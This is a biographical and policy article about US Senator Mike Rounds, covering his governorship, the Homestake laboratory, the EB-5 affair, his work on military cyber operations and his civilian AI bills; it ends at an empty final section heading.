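# Mike Rounds: From South Dakota Governor to US Senator on Cyber and AI Policy

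## State senator, governor and US senator: the offices and elections

Mike Rounds is a Republican from Pierre, the capital of South Dakota, who has represented the state in the United States Senate since January 2015. He previously spent ten years in the state senate and eight as governor, and he won a third six-year term in the US Senate in November 2026. He is known in AI policy for leading the Republicans on the Senate's military cybersecurity subcommittee since 2017 and for co-chairing the Senate AI Caucus. These posts give him a role in both military and civilian AI policy.

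### From insurance to the governor's office

Rounds worked in insurance and real estate as a partner in Fischer, Rounds & Associates. He entered politics in 1990 by beating an incumbent state senator, Jacqueline Kelley, 53% to 47%, and won the next four elections by wider margins. The South Dakota Legislature's official record, *M. Michael Rounds*, lists him as minority whip in 1993 and 1994 and majority leader from 1995 to 2000. Term limits, which South Dakota voters had adopted in 1992, then forced him to leave the state senate.

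John Thune, then a congressman, was the front-runner in the 2002 race for governor until late 2001, when he chose to run for the US Senate instead. Two well-funded Republicans then entered: Mark Barnett, the state attorney general, and Steve Kirby, a former lieutenant governor. Rounds decided he could not compete with them and told friends he would not run. He told Insurance Journal (2004) that he regretted this within a weekend, and he entered the race in December. He spent less than $200,000 on the primary, according to Insurance Journal (2002), while his two rivals spent $2.5 million and $1.7 million.

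Barnett and Kirby spent much of that money fighting each other bitterly over Kirby's business investments. Rounds stayed out of it and won with 44.3% of the vote, to Barnett's 29.5% and Kirby's 26.1%. In an Argus Leader report, reprinted in part in SoDakGovs' *Rounds upset Barnett and Kirby, 20 years ago today* (2022), Terry Woster wrote that Rounds might have been "the only person in South Dakota who seemed unsurprised". In November Rounds beat the Democrat Jim Abbott, president of the University of South Dakota, by 56.8% to 41.9%. Four years later he beat Jack Billion, a retired surgeon, by 61.7% to 36.1%.

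On the same day in 2006, voters repealed an abortion ban that Rounds had signed in March. The law banned all abortions except those necessary to save the mother's life. Opponents had gathered more than twice the signatures needed to put it on the ballot, and it never took effect.

### The 2010 Initiative

Rounds's science policy is the part of his governorship most relevant to his later career. In *Research hotbed*, a 2015 survey of research in South Dakota, Swenson traced the state's interest in research to October 2003, when Rounds released the 2010 Initiative. Two of the plan's five economic goals were to make South Dakota a leader in research and technology and to raise the state's yearly output by $10 billion.

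A spokesman for Rounds told Physics Today that South Dakota was "dead last" in federal research money among the states and four territories (*South Dakota Going Underground to Lure Research Dollars*, 2005). The administration wanted the state to reach the top 30 by 2010.

Its main tool was a set of research centres at the public universities. Faculty members submitted proposals, and a state council chose among them. The state funded each chosen centre for up to five years, after which the centre needed outside funding. The first round drew 11 proposals, and four centres received a total of $2.8 million, according to SSTI (2004), a nonprofit that follows state technology programmes. The largest grant, $900,000, went to the University of South Dakota for research on how cells grow, die and respond to stress. The other grants funded research on infectious disease, nanoparticles and light-activated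 materials.

None of those four subjects was computing, but in October 2008 the council funded work closer to Rounds's later interests. It gave $2 million to Dakota State University for a centre to protect the country's financial infrastructure. *DSU To Develop a National Center For Financial Protection* (2008) lists Citibank, Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve and the Department of Homeland Security among the centre's partners.

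One estimate put federal and private funding of the first five centres at $59 million over the first four years. After five years the state's Office of Commercialization, part of the department that promoted the programme, claimed a $111 million impact on the economy, 550 new jobs and eight patent applications. SSTI reported those figures and called them a substantial return on an initial $3 million. That comparison probably overstates the return, because more than $77 million of the "impact" was research spending rather than results, and the $3 million was only the first instalment of the state's support.

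The return appears more modest in later figures. According to the South Dakota Governor's Office of Economic Development, three centres received almost $3.67 million from the state in 2015 and brought in $7 million from outside, a little under two dollars for each state dollar. The office also reported that ten earlier centres were still operating without state support, which was the aim of the five-year rule.

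Paul Turman of the South Dakota Board of Regents, which governs the public universities, told Swenson that federal funding to the state's schools had risen from about $30 million a year to roughly $100 million in fifteen years. This is a better test than the impact estimates, since federal agencies had to decide that the work deserved funding. But the fifteen years began before Rounds became governor and ended well after he left, so he can take credit for only part of the rise. He can also take only part of the credit for the state meeting its $10 billion goal early, because a state's output grows for many reasons besides a governor's plan.

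### The Homestake laboratory

Rounds took a larger gamble on a disused gold mine. The Homestake mine, in the Black Hills town of Lead, was 8,000 feet deep. Its owner, Barrick Gold, had closed it in 2001. Physicists wanted a deep site because rock blocks the cosmic radiation that drowns out faint signals, such as those they hope to detect from dark matter. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, was planning a national underground laboratory, and Homestake was a candidate site.

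In 2004 Rounds signed the law that created the South Dakota Science and Technology Authority, which now owns the Homestake site, according to the Sanford Underground Research Facility's *South Dakota Science and Technology Authority celebrates 20 years*. The following July the NSF narrowed its choice to Homestake and the Henderson mine in Colorado. Homestake was at a disadvantage because it had been sealed for two years and its lower levels were filling with water, and some scientists feared that repairs would cost too much.

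Rounds responded with a plan to open a state laboratory without waiting for the NSF. At his urging, the legislature authorised $19.9 million for a laboratory 4,850 feet down, bringing the sum at risk to more than $45 million, Physics Today reported in December 2005. The state would spend none of the new money until scientists had committed to doing research there. Officials hoped a working laboratory would resolve the doubts about the mine's condition and attract research money even if the NSF chose Colorado. Chang Jung, the physicist who led the rival bid, called the plan "bold and risky". An NSF spokesman did not think it would affect the decision.

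Barrick transferred the Homestake mine to the South Dakota Science and Technology Authority in 2006. The authority then expected to spend about $32.1 million on an interim laboratory through 2012 and had access to about $44 million, according to *Gov. Rounds and SD Science and Technology Authority Complete Land Closing*, from the South Dakota Governor's Office. Also in 2006, T. Denny Sanford, a South Dakota banker and philanthropist, gave $70 million. The NSF chose Homestake in July 2007, according to Berkeley Lab's *Homestake Strikes Gold Again* (2007).

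The national laboratory never came about in that form. *The Sanford Underground Research Facility at Homestake* (2015) describes how the National Science Board, which governs the NSF, halted the project and the Department of Energy stepped in to support the site. Because the state had started early, it already had a laboratory to offer a second federal sponsor. Otherwise, a losing or cancelled bid would have left it with a flooded mine. The facility now has 220 full-time and part-time staff, according to *Construction and Science of SURF* (2026). Its owner's forecast of a $2 billion benefit to the state this decade deserves more caution because it comes from an anniversary announcement.

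Several people deserve credit for the laboratory. The Sanford Underground Research Facility's *SDSTA dedicates Rounds Operations Center* (2021) gives the state's appropriation as $45.5 million, slightly more than the $42.2 million in the 2015 paper, and says that this money helped secure Sanford's gift. It also mentions a $10 million federal grant that Tim Johnson, then a Democratic US senator, had obtained. The article praises Rounds, as expected for the naming of a building after him. Physics Today's account of the governor's push for the money is stronger evidence because it was written while the outcome was still in doubt. One of Rounds's later bills, the Homestake AI Act, shares the mine's name.

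### The EB-5 affair

The same pursuit of outside investment led to the worst controversy of Rounds's governorship. EB-5 is a federal programme that offers permanent residence to foreigners who invest $500,000 or more in American businesses that create jobs. South Dakota used it to finance large dairies and Northern Beef Packers, a beef-packing plant in Aberdeen that later went bankrupt. Joop Bollen ran the state's programme, first from a state university office and then through a private company, SDRC Inc.

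Rounds's own role mainly concerns a $1 million state grant to the plant in December 2010, a month before he left office. Richard Benda, the cabinet secretary who oversaw the programme, was also about to leave for a job at SDRC, monitoring the plant's loans. Investigators later alleged that Benda had redirected $550,000 of the grant to pay his own salary there. Benda killed himself in October 2013 while facing indictment.

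Rounds told a legislative committee in writing that he had approved the grant to reimburse construction costs the plant had already paid, according to B102.7's *Rounds Releases EB-5 Answers to GOAC*. He said he had not known of any diversion and that the state issued the cheque after his term ended. He also denied negotiating Bollen's contract, which the state had awarded without competing bids. He wrote that the law did not require bids because the contract was worth less than $50,000.

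It is less clear whether Rounds approved another $600,000 in state aid for the plant, which Benda authorised shortly before leaving. Rounds said he had neither approved it nor known of it, according to the Associated Press' *Former Governor Mike Rounds Says He Didn’t Approve $600K for Northern Beef* (2014). But The Hill's *FBI investigation into controversial SD visa program active* reported that an aide to Dennis Daugaard, Rounds's successor, said governors typically signed off on loans above $100,000. Rounds did know before he left office that Benda was going to work for an investor in the plant. "My staff told me," he said, as quoted in The Fiscal Times' *Late-Breaking Scandal Could Shake Up SD Senate Race*. He could not recall whether he learned this before or after approving aid, and he later said that Benda had misled him.

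The state's inquiries did not implicate Rounds. Attorney General Marty Jackley said in 2013 that Rounds was not a target of the state's investigation. The legislative committee's final report named Benda as the only culprit, according to WNAX's *Final EB-5 Report Released*. Bollen pleaded guilty in 2017 to one felony count over the handling of property pledged as security and received two years' probation and a $2,000 fine, according to the South Dakota Attorney General's *Bollen Pleads Guilty to Unauthorized Disposal of Personal Property* (2017).

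The remaining criticism concerns supervision. State auditors found that Benda had not disclosed his next job and should have been required to withdraw from decisions about the plant. They also found a "material weakness" in the state's procedures for conflicts of interest, and Rounds accepted their advice to adopt a disclosure policy. He said in Drovers' *South Dakota’s Help for Northern Beef was About $4.3M* that taxpayers lost nothing "on the bankruptcy", but that leaves out the $550,000. In favour of the wider programme, state officials counted 26 businesses, most of them still operating in 2014, and more than $642 million in investment.

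### Three Senate elections and the work of a senator

The affair threatened Rounds's first Senate campaign. Tim Johnson was retiring, and Republicans had counted on winning his seat to help them take control of the Senate. The Associated Press article *Rounds' struggles increase attention on SD race* reported that by October 2014 the Democrats' Senate campaign committee was preparing to spend $1 million in the state. Rounds's campaign manager accused outside groups of lying about Rounds. Rounds won the four-way race with 50.4% of the vote, ahead of the Democrat Rick Weiland (29.5%) and two independents, the former senator Larry Pressler (17.1%) and Gordon Howie (3.0%).

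Rounds won more easily in 2020, taking 75% in the Republican primary and about 66% in the general election against the Democrat Dan Ahlers. In 2026 the Democratic nominee withdrew in August, leaving Brian Bengs, an independent and retired Air Force officer, as his only opponent. Two October polls by a Democratic firm had Bengs slightly ahead, but Rounds won by 60.5% to 39.5%, about five points below his 2020 share.

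In the Congress that began in January 2025, Rounds sits on five committees, which DRG News (2025) lists:

- Appropriations
- Armed Services
- Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs
- Intelligence
- Indian Affairs

Senators do most of their detailed work in committees, where they question officials, hold hearings and rewrite bills before the full Senate votes. The chair of each committee and subcommittee comes from the majority party and largely decides which subjects get a hearing. The ranking member, who is the minority's senior member, can press witnesses and bargain over the text but does not control the agenda. A caucus is an informal group of legislators who share an interest. It can arrange briefings and gather support for a bill, but it lacks a committee's powers, including the power to send a bill to the floor.

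Most bills never get a vote of their own, so senators try to add their proposals to a larger bill that is likely to pass. For military matters, that bill is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. A senator who wants the Pentagon to write a strategy, set up an office or report on a problem can try to put a few paragraphs into the NDAA instead of steering a separate bill through both chambers. The Armed Services Committee drafts the Senate's version, so its members can add such provisions before the rest of the Senate sees the text. The NDAA sets policy and authorises spending, but the money comes through separate bills from the Appropriations Committee, which Rounds joined in 2025.

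## Overseeing military cyber operations

Rounds's first major proposal on military cyber policy was the Cyber Act of War Act of 2016, which would have required the president to set out how the United States decides whether a cyberattack is an act of war. Eight months later he became the first chair of a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. As chair, he argued for giving the military more freedom to attack foreign networks.

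### When a cyberattack is an act of war

The idea for the bill came from an Armed Services Committee hearing in February 2016. Rounds asked Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, who then ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, whether such a law would help. Stewart replied that clear definitions separating ordinary cyber events from acts of war would be "extremely helpful", according to SC Magazine's *Senate bill asks Obama administration to define cyber war*. Rounds introduced the bill that May with Angus King, an independent senator from Maine.

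The U.S. Senate's *Cyber Act of War Act of 2016* (2016) would have given the president 180 days to write a policy for deciding when a cyber operation against the United States amounts to an act of war. The president would also have had to revise the Law of War Manual, the Defense Department's guide to the legal rules of armed conflict, and send both documents to the defence committees in Congress. The policy had to consider how far the effects of a cyberattack may be equivalent to those of a conventional attack, including physical destruction or casualties, as well as "intangible effects of significant scope, intensity ...". The bill did not define "intangible" or "significant".

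Both considerations apply to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures Entertainment, in which hackers linked to the North Korean government stole and published the film studio's files and disabled many of its computers. The first weighs against calling it an act of war, because the attack killed nobody and did far less damage than a bomb would have. The second is harder to apply, because the effects on Sony were serious and lasted for months but fell mainly on one company. A president could reasonably have judged them significant or not. President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism". Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency and the CIA, thought the phrase too mild, but told SC Magazine that nobody yet had a settled way to tell vandalism from crime, terrorism or war.

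An attack on the power grid could be a much clearer case. If hackers cut off electricity to several states for two weeks in January, people would die in unheated homes and in hospitals whose generators ran out of fuel, much as they would if an enemy had bombed the power stations. That would satisfy the first consideration. But if the power came back within hours and nobody died, the case would rest on disruption alone. Hackers caused a blackout across part of western Ukraine in December 2015. Geller described it in *Senators want a clear definition of cyberwar, but international law remains murky* as the first confirmed cyberattack to disrupt physical civilian infrastructure.

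Rounds gave an example that falls between these two. He told SDPB, South Dakota's public broadcaster, that an attack might not directly kill anyone but "could destroy an economy" and cost billions of dollars over several months. Whether that was an act of war would depend almost entirely on the second consideration, which is much vaguer than the first, so the bill gave the president the least guidance on the kind of attack Rounds used to argue for it.

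### The dispute over deciding in advance

Rounds mainly argued that a president should not have to work out the rules during a crisis. In the Washington Examiner's *How should the U.S. declare cyberwar?*, he said, "Do it now before we have an emergency situation." He wanted a policy that could pass from one administration to the next, and he expected it to deter attacks by warning adversaries that crossing certain red lines would have consequences.

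He also argued that the bill would help the military respond quickly. He told SDPB that a cyberattack can happen within milliseconds, and told SC Magazine that with guidance in advance, the military would not have to wake the president in the middle of the night. This argument does not support the bill very well, because a policy on what counts as war would not authorise anyone to respond. That authority depends on which powers the president has delegated. A quick response also requires knowing who attacked, and military analysts told SC Magazine that this is seldom clear enough to justify a conventional strike.

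*The Cyber Act of War Act*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, made the sharpest criticism of the bill. Rounds had called in the Wall Street Journal for "a clear and concise definition" of a cyber act of war, but the bill required only a process for judging cases, and the government already had one. In 2012 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, had said that cyber activities causing death, injury or significant destruction would probably count as a use of force. He also named factors to weigh in each case, such as the attacker, target, effects and intent. The Obama administration had applied such criteria to the attack on Sony and concluded that it was not an act of war.

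The Council on Foreign Relations also objected to defining a cyber act of war at all. It argued that a low threshold would lead adversaries to test whether the United States meant to treat minor attacks as war, while a high one would give them an incentive to operate just below it. Either threshold could make American threats less credible. Jason Healey, who researches cyber conflict at Columbia University, told Geller that no definition of an act of war exists for conventional conflict either, because the decision is ultimately political.

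Rounds denied that the bill called for a rigid definition. He told reporters that he wanted the administration to spell out the options rather than have Congress dictate them. This reasonably answers the worry about fixed thresholds but not the rest of the criticism, because a flexible policy would not be the clear and concise definition he had asked for.

A written policy still has some value, even if it is flexible. Zenko noted in an earlier article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Preventing Conflict in Cyberspace Triggered by Miscalculation*, that officials at congressional hearings had struggled to define an act of war in cyberspace. An adversary who doesn't know what counts as an act of war may commit one by accident. Timothy Edgar, a former privacy official in the Obama White House, told Geller that any definition would have to be rather general, but that Congress and the executive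 branch would do well to discuss the question before a major attack. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw little use in defining an act of war but favoured a clearer public statement of how the United States would respond to various kinds of attack.

### What the defence law kept

The bill had little chance of passing by itself. Senate leaders sent it to the Foreign Relations Committee, where Rounds had little influence because he was not a member (Chemical Facility Security News, 2016), and it died there (LegiScan, *Cyber Act of War Act of 2016*, 2016). The Armed Services Committee, however, added Rounds and King's proposal to its version of the NDAA for fiscal 2017. In *Rounds Statement on Committee Passage of NDAA*, Rounds called a clear definition "the first step" in defending the electric grid, transport and water supplies (Office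 of Senator Mike Rounds).

The committee's text was stronger than the original bill. According to *Senate Report 114-255*, it would have required the president to identify which actions in cyberspace constitute an act of war, not just develop a policy for deciding. The president would also have had to explain how the law of war applies to the Pentagon's cyber operations, describe the circumstances that would call for a response, and declare a policy on America's own use of cyber weapons. The committee kept Rounds's two considerations and added two more: whether an attack must involve a use of force to count as war, and how the law of neutrality applies when an attack passes through networks in neutral countries.

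The committee had lost patience with the Obama administration. An earlier report on cyber deterrence, ordered by Congress, had arrived more than a year and a half late, and the committee criticised its "lack of seriousness and focus". This time the committee wanted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, to report first on the options for deterring Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups. The president's answer on acts of war would be due 60 days later.

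House and Senate negotiators then merged this section with another, on the cyber powers that the president had delegated to the secretary of defense. Chemical Facility Security News gives the combined section's title as "Reports on deterrence of adversaries in cyberspace", which doesn't mention acts of war. The law, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017* (2016), took effect on 23 December 2016. It kept the requirement for a report on military and nonmilitary ways to deter attacks, according to The Hill's *Compromise defense bill tells Trump to spell out cyberwarfare strategy*. Rounds's own language became looser too. In a Fox News article in early January, he wrote of defining when a cyberattack "requires a military response", which a president could order without deciding that the country was at war.

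Meanwhile, Marcel Lettre, the under secretary of defense for intelligence, told the Armed Services Committee that the president would decide case by case. His written replies to a September 2016 hearing came out a year later, as the Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported. Lettre wrote that attacks causing significant loss of life, injury, destruction of critical infrastructure or "serious economic impact" would deserve close assessment. He said that nothing that had happened to the United States so far had qualified. These criteria are close to Rounds's two considerations, and the reference to economic harm covers the example that worried him most, but they placed no new limits on the president's discretion.

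The Senate's version of the next year's NDAA set out a distinct doctrine for cyber warfare. The Hill reported that the Trump administration objected to the doctrine as an intrusion on the president's powers, and the final bill dropped it. Congress instead required the president to submit a policy and received a six-page memorandum. The negotiators on the fiscal 2019 NDAA called the memorandum incomplete and said they were disappointed (U.S. Congress, 2018).

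In that bill Congress wrote a policy itself. The Washington Times (2018) reported that it applied to attacks intended to cause casualties, significantly disrupt society or government, threaten the military, or achieve an effect "comparable to an armed attack". This came closer to the public red lines that Rounds had wanted in 2016, although reports of the provision do not credit him with it. Adversaries could tell roughly which attacks would prompt a response, but less clearly what the response would be. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* noted that the United States had not published a list of responses, and that such a list would deter attacks only if the government followed it consistently.

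### The Cybersecurity Subcommittee

John McCain, the Arizona Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, created the Cybersecurity Subcommittee in January 2017. He had considered the idea two years earlier, after the Sony attack. He returned to it after Russian hackers interfered in the 2016 presidential election, partly to strengthen the committee's oversight of cybersecurity, according to Nextgov's *Rounds to Lead Senate Armed Services Cyber Panel*.

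Rounds was a little surprising as the choice for chair because he was two years into his first term and had "limited relevant experience", according to CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity subcommittee formed under Senate Armed Services*. Apart from the Cyber Act of War Act, he had sponsored a bill to sanction Iranian hackers and cosponsored a similar one aimed at North Korea, and neither had become law. The ranking member, Florida Democrat Bill Nelson, had been in the Senate since 2001, but CyberScoop found only a handful of loosely related bills in his record too.

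The subcommittee oversees the Defense Department's cyber forces and policies and handles legislation on them. The most important of those forces is US Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks foreign ones. Congress had just ordered the Pentagon to make it a full combatant command, so it would no longer report through another command. Rounds said the Pentagon's role in protecting civilian infrastructure was "of particular concern" to him, but the subcommittee had limited power over that role. The Department of Homeland Security led the protection of civilian infrastructure, and the Pentagon helped when asked. Nextgov judged that a larger military role would probably need a new law.

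Rounds chaired the Armed Services Cybersecurity Subcommittee from 2017 to 2021, was its ranking member from 2021 to 2025 while Democrats controlled the Senate, and became chair again in 2025, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds to Chair Armed Services Cybersecurity Subcommittee in 119th Congress*. His current term as chair runs until this Congress ends in January 2027.

Rounds's contribution to the cyber legislation of these years is hard to measure. When he began his second term as chair in 2019, he said that the subcommittee's work had led to laws that improved the Pentagon's cyber efforts "both offensively and defensively", but his office's announcement, *Rounds to Chair Armed Services Cybersecurity Subcommittee in 116th Congress*, does not name any of them. Much of the subcommittee's work also goes into the NDAA, which many members help write.

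His hearings give a better idea of his views, which had changed since 2016. In 2016 he had hoped to deter attacks by announcing red lines and threatening to punish anyone who crossed them. Early in 2018 he held a hearing on the Pentagon's role in defending elections. In his opening statement, reproduced in the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Delivers Opening Statement at Cybersecurity Subcommittee Hearing*, he agreed with Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, that "Cold War models of deterrence won't work". Rounds also said that Russia had probed election systems in 21 states before the 2016 vote, but that there was no evidence it had changed the outcome.

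During the Cold War, the threat of massive retaliation was meant to prevent a few catastrophic acts. Cyberattacks happen all the time, and most are too small for such a threat to be believable. Rounds concluded that the American "posture of restraint" had failed and that the United States had to impose consequences on its attackers. The military needed permission to act before it could do that regularly.

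### Authority to attack

Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) set President Obama's rules for offensive cyber operations. In August 2018 the Trump administration replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is classified, so the public knows only its outline. The two differ mainly in who has to agree before an operation can begin.

Under PPD-20, if Cyber Command wanted to disable, for example, a foreign server that hackers were using against American banks, it first drew up a plan and put it through an interagency process in which other departments could object. The secretary of defense often could not give final approval. The Armed Services Committee complained in its 2016 report that the president was withholding powers over cyber operations that the secretary would have had in other kinds of warfare. Officials therefore settled policy questions case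 by case, as the head of Cyber Command told the committee that April.

NSPM-13 allows the president to delegate some of this authority to the secretary of defense in advance for a particular mission. The secretary can then use it without going back to the White House for each operation. John Bolton, the national security adviser, presented the change as freeing the Pentagon from the interagency process, according to C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military technology. But the process remained, since officials still spoke of getting operations through it.

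Congress removed a second obstacle in section 1632 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA. Federal law requires the president to personally approve each covert action, an operation abroad in which the government intends to hide its role, and to report it to the intelligence committees. The law exempts "traditional military activities", but it was unclear whether a secret cyber operation outside a war zone qualified. If not, the military might need the same approval as the CIA.

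Section 1632 established that clandestine military cyber operations are traditional military activities. According to the U.S. Code, it covers operations that the military conducts in secret with authorisation from the president or the secretary of defense. The White House strongly supported this language, according to The Hill's *Cyber warfare policy included in final version of annual defense policy bill*. Rounds chaired the subcommittee responsible for cyber legislation at the time, but this does not show that he wrote the section.

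The section does not authorise any particular operation or change the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that restricts the president's use of force without approval from Congress. It also preserves the military's duty to report sensitive cyber operations. The previous year's NDAA, *H. R. 2810*, requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after such an operation.

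C4ISRNET reported that another provision of the 2019 law allowed the military to "disrupt, defeat and deter" an active and systematic campaign of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran.

Rounds welcomed the new rules at a hearing on 26 September 2018. He said that PPD-20 had "virtually paralyzed" Cyber Command's offensive operations outside armed conflict, and that adversaries had been attacking the United States "with virtual impunity". Stewart, whose answer had encouraged Rounds to write the 2016 bill, was now the command's deputy commander. He testified that the limits on its authority had caused him "much frustration" six months earlier and that the government was now in a "much better place". His testimony supports Rounds's complaint, though Stewart's command had just gained power. The Armed Services Committee's complaints in 2016 show that the frustration was older than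 the Trump administration. None of this shows how many worthwhile or bad operations PPD-20 stopped.

The old process was slow partly because it gave more people a chance to object. A diplomat might know that an operation would damage relations with an ally whose networks it crossed, or an intelligence officer that it would expose a valuable source. Delegation makes such problems easier to miss, and the 48-hour notice cannot replace those objections because it reaches Congress after the operation. Dave Weinstein, a former civilian employee of Cyber Command, warned in C4ISRNET of a repeat of NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine that spread around the world and cost billions of dollars. A former official said at a conference that month that international law is unclear about planting malware in a foreign network for possible later use.

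Even supporters did not know how much the new policy would change, and one government official told the same conference that leaders would find out only when they wrote the first plans under it. Before the midterm elections that November, Cyber Command disrupted the networks of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread propaganda online. The Hoover Institution cites this as an example of "Defend Forward", the Pentagon's strategy of confronting adversaries in foreign networks before they can do harm. The operation was limited and far less risky than one like NotPetya, so it was a fairly easy test of the new approach.

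Rounds has continued to favour a more active military role. When he became chair again in 2025, he said the Pentagon needed the people and tools to respond "swiftly and decisively" to cyberattacks, and the ability to conduct offensive operations "when the situation dictates". He also sits on the Intelligence Committee, which receives the reports on covert action, so he has a view of secret cyber operations whether or not section 1632 treats them as traditional military activities.

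## Writing AI policy for civilian life

Rounds told The Hill (2023) that he became interested in AI on the Armed Services Committee, while working on ways to detect cyberattacks. He also cited the medical technology that had prolonged the life of his wife, Jean, who died of cancer in 2021. Most of his civilian AI bills have concerned either medicine and science or finance, which he oversees as a member of the Banking Committee.

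Rounds's first leading role in civilian AI policy was in the Senate AI Caucus. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat and engineer, had founded it in 2019 with Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican. Portman retired in January 2023, and Rounds replaced him as co-chair. The caucus claims credit for 15 bills that became law, including the first to set rules for the federal government's own use of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* from Heinrich's office. Little of that record dates from Rounds's time as co-chair. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* already put the total at 15 in September 2023, and the laws that Heinrich's office names all come from the 2019–2020 Congress.

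### The AI Working Group

In spring 2023 Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat and then majority leader, recruited Rounds, Heinrich and the Indiana Republican Todd Young to help lead the Senate's response to AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November. The four senators first met on 17 May, a day after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to regulate the technology. They then spoke almost every week, often over coffee in Schumer's office. Rounds brought knowledge of national security and a reputation for patience. Daniel Lerner, a former Armed Services aide who had worked with him on cyber policy, told Bloomberg Government that Rounds would spend hours digging into a problem.

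The group began by teaching other senators about AI, through three briefings that summer and nine "insight forums" in the autumn. The first forum brought together 22 experts from business, civil rights, defence, research, labour and the arts, according to *READ OUT*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates were among them, and Rounds moderated the afternoon session. He also hosted a panel on AI in cancer research for the group.

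The forums were open to all senators but closed to the public and the press. Rounds said the aim was "to get these folks to share as much information as possible", according to The Hill's *Senate AI co-chairman says action this year unlikely* (2023). Executives may well speak more freely in private, but nobody outside the room could check or challenge what they told senators, and their companies had a direct interest in the laws under discussion.

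Schumer predicted in July 2023 that a package of legislation would follow within months, while Heinrich thought 2024 was more realistic. In May 2024 the group instead published a roadmap that summarised the forums and listed topics for the Senate's committees to take up. The group backed spending $32 billion a year on AI outside defence, though the roadmap could not provide any money. In a handout for South Dakota legislators that August, Rounds described the roadmap's approach to regulation as "light touch".

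Supporters in South Dakota liked the roadmap's breadth. The president of Dakota State University praised its attention to research and training, and the state's newspaper association welcomed its coverage of local journalism, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *South Dakota Stakeholders Respond to Rounds’ AI Roadmap*. Civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, objected that the roadmap was specific about spending but vague about protecting people from harm. Groups worried about AI safety wanted binding law. The Center for AI Policy's *South Dakotans Have a Unique Opportunity to Call for Safe AI Legislation* called for an office that could hold bad actors liable under civil and criminal law, and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

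The group said the committees should write the laws. Rounds had given his reason the previous September, when an interviewer asked about a proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for a single AI regulator and licences for AI companies. He called the proposal "an interesting concept" but said committees understood how AI fitted into the businesses they already oversaw. Young added that Congress did not have to solve everything at once.

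This argument is convincing for medical devices or bank loans, which existing committees and agencies know well. It is weaker for a general-purpose model that can write software, give medical advice and help design a weapon, because no single committee is responsible for all of those uses. Heinrich acknowledged the problem in the same interview, saying that senators would have to find the gaps between committees and try to fill them.

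The group's work did not lead to a comprehensive law. More than two years after the roadmap, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no AI safety bill seemed to have a critical mass of support.

### Bills on health and science

Rounds followed the roadmap with five narrower bills in August 2024, described in his office's *Rounds Introduces Artificial Intelligence Policy Package*. One of them, the GUIDE AI Act, addressed a shortage of usable medical data. Researchers need many records to train an AI system to recognise a disease, but hospitals and laboratories keep theirs separately. The bill would have set up a central exchange for biomedical data through the National Institutes of Health, the National Library of Medicine and the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers.

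Rounds told the state legislators that the GUIDE AI Act would improve health care in rural areas. It might do so if the exchange included rural patients, since a system trained mostly on patients at large city hospitals may work less well for others. But the act would not address a shortage of doctors or a long drive to a clinic.

The Consumers LEARN AI Act sought to improve the public's understanding of AI through a national literacy strategy, guidance on particular uses and a media campaign. The Increasing AI Transparency in Financial Services Act would have required reports on how the government regulates AI in finance. Another bill would have created the testing programme for banks discussed below. These bills lapsed without becoming law when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

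The fifth bill was easier to advance because it concerned the military. It called for a pilot programme that would use AI to run the Pentagon's depots, shipyards and factories more efficiently, and the Armed Services Committee added it to the Senate's version of the NDAA for fiscal 2025. Rounds had no comparable yearly law to attach his health and consumer bills to.

In 2025 Rounds and Heinrich introduced the Health Tech Investment Act, which would place AI services cleared by the Food and Drug Administration in a temporary Medicare payment category for at least five years. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, would collect cost data during that time and then set a permanent rate. A hospital may hesitate to buy AI software, such as a tool that looks for blocked arteries in heart scans, if it doesn't know what Medicare will pay for each use. The bill would make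 it less risky for hospitals to adopt new tools, but Medicare might spend years paying for some that turn out to be poor value.

Rounds introduced the Homestake AI Act, S. 4991, on 15 July 2026 with Heinrich as cosponsor. It is the first bill from their American Science Acceleration Project, which aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030. The two senators asked for ideas from outside Congress and used the responses to write the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026).

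The bill is based on the idea that AI could find new treatments in organisms that scientists have barely studied. It would create a Department of Energy pilot programme to collect samples from unusual places, including extreme environments and places at risk of destruction in the coming decades. Researchers would sequence the genomes of the plants, animals and microbes, and catalogue their metabolites, the small molecules that organisms produce. An AI system could then search the data for molecules that might work as drugs.

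Rounds said the data "could unlock cures" for Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancer. That is possible, but after finding a promising molecule, researchers still have to show in the laboratory and then in patients that it is safe and works. This usually takes years and often fails. The programme would speed up the search for candidates much more than the trials, so it could only partly help with the project's tenfold goal.

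The bill's backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, three South Dakota universities and the state authority that owns the Homestake laboratory, which Rounds helped to create as governor. The authority could benefit directly, because a deep mine is an obvious place to look for microbes that live in extreme conditions. Both this bill and the Health Tech Investment Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

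### Testing AI in banks

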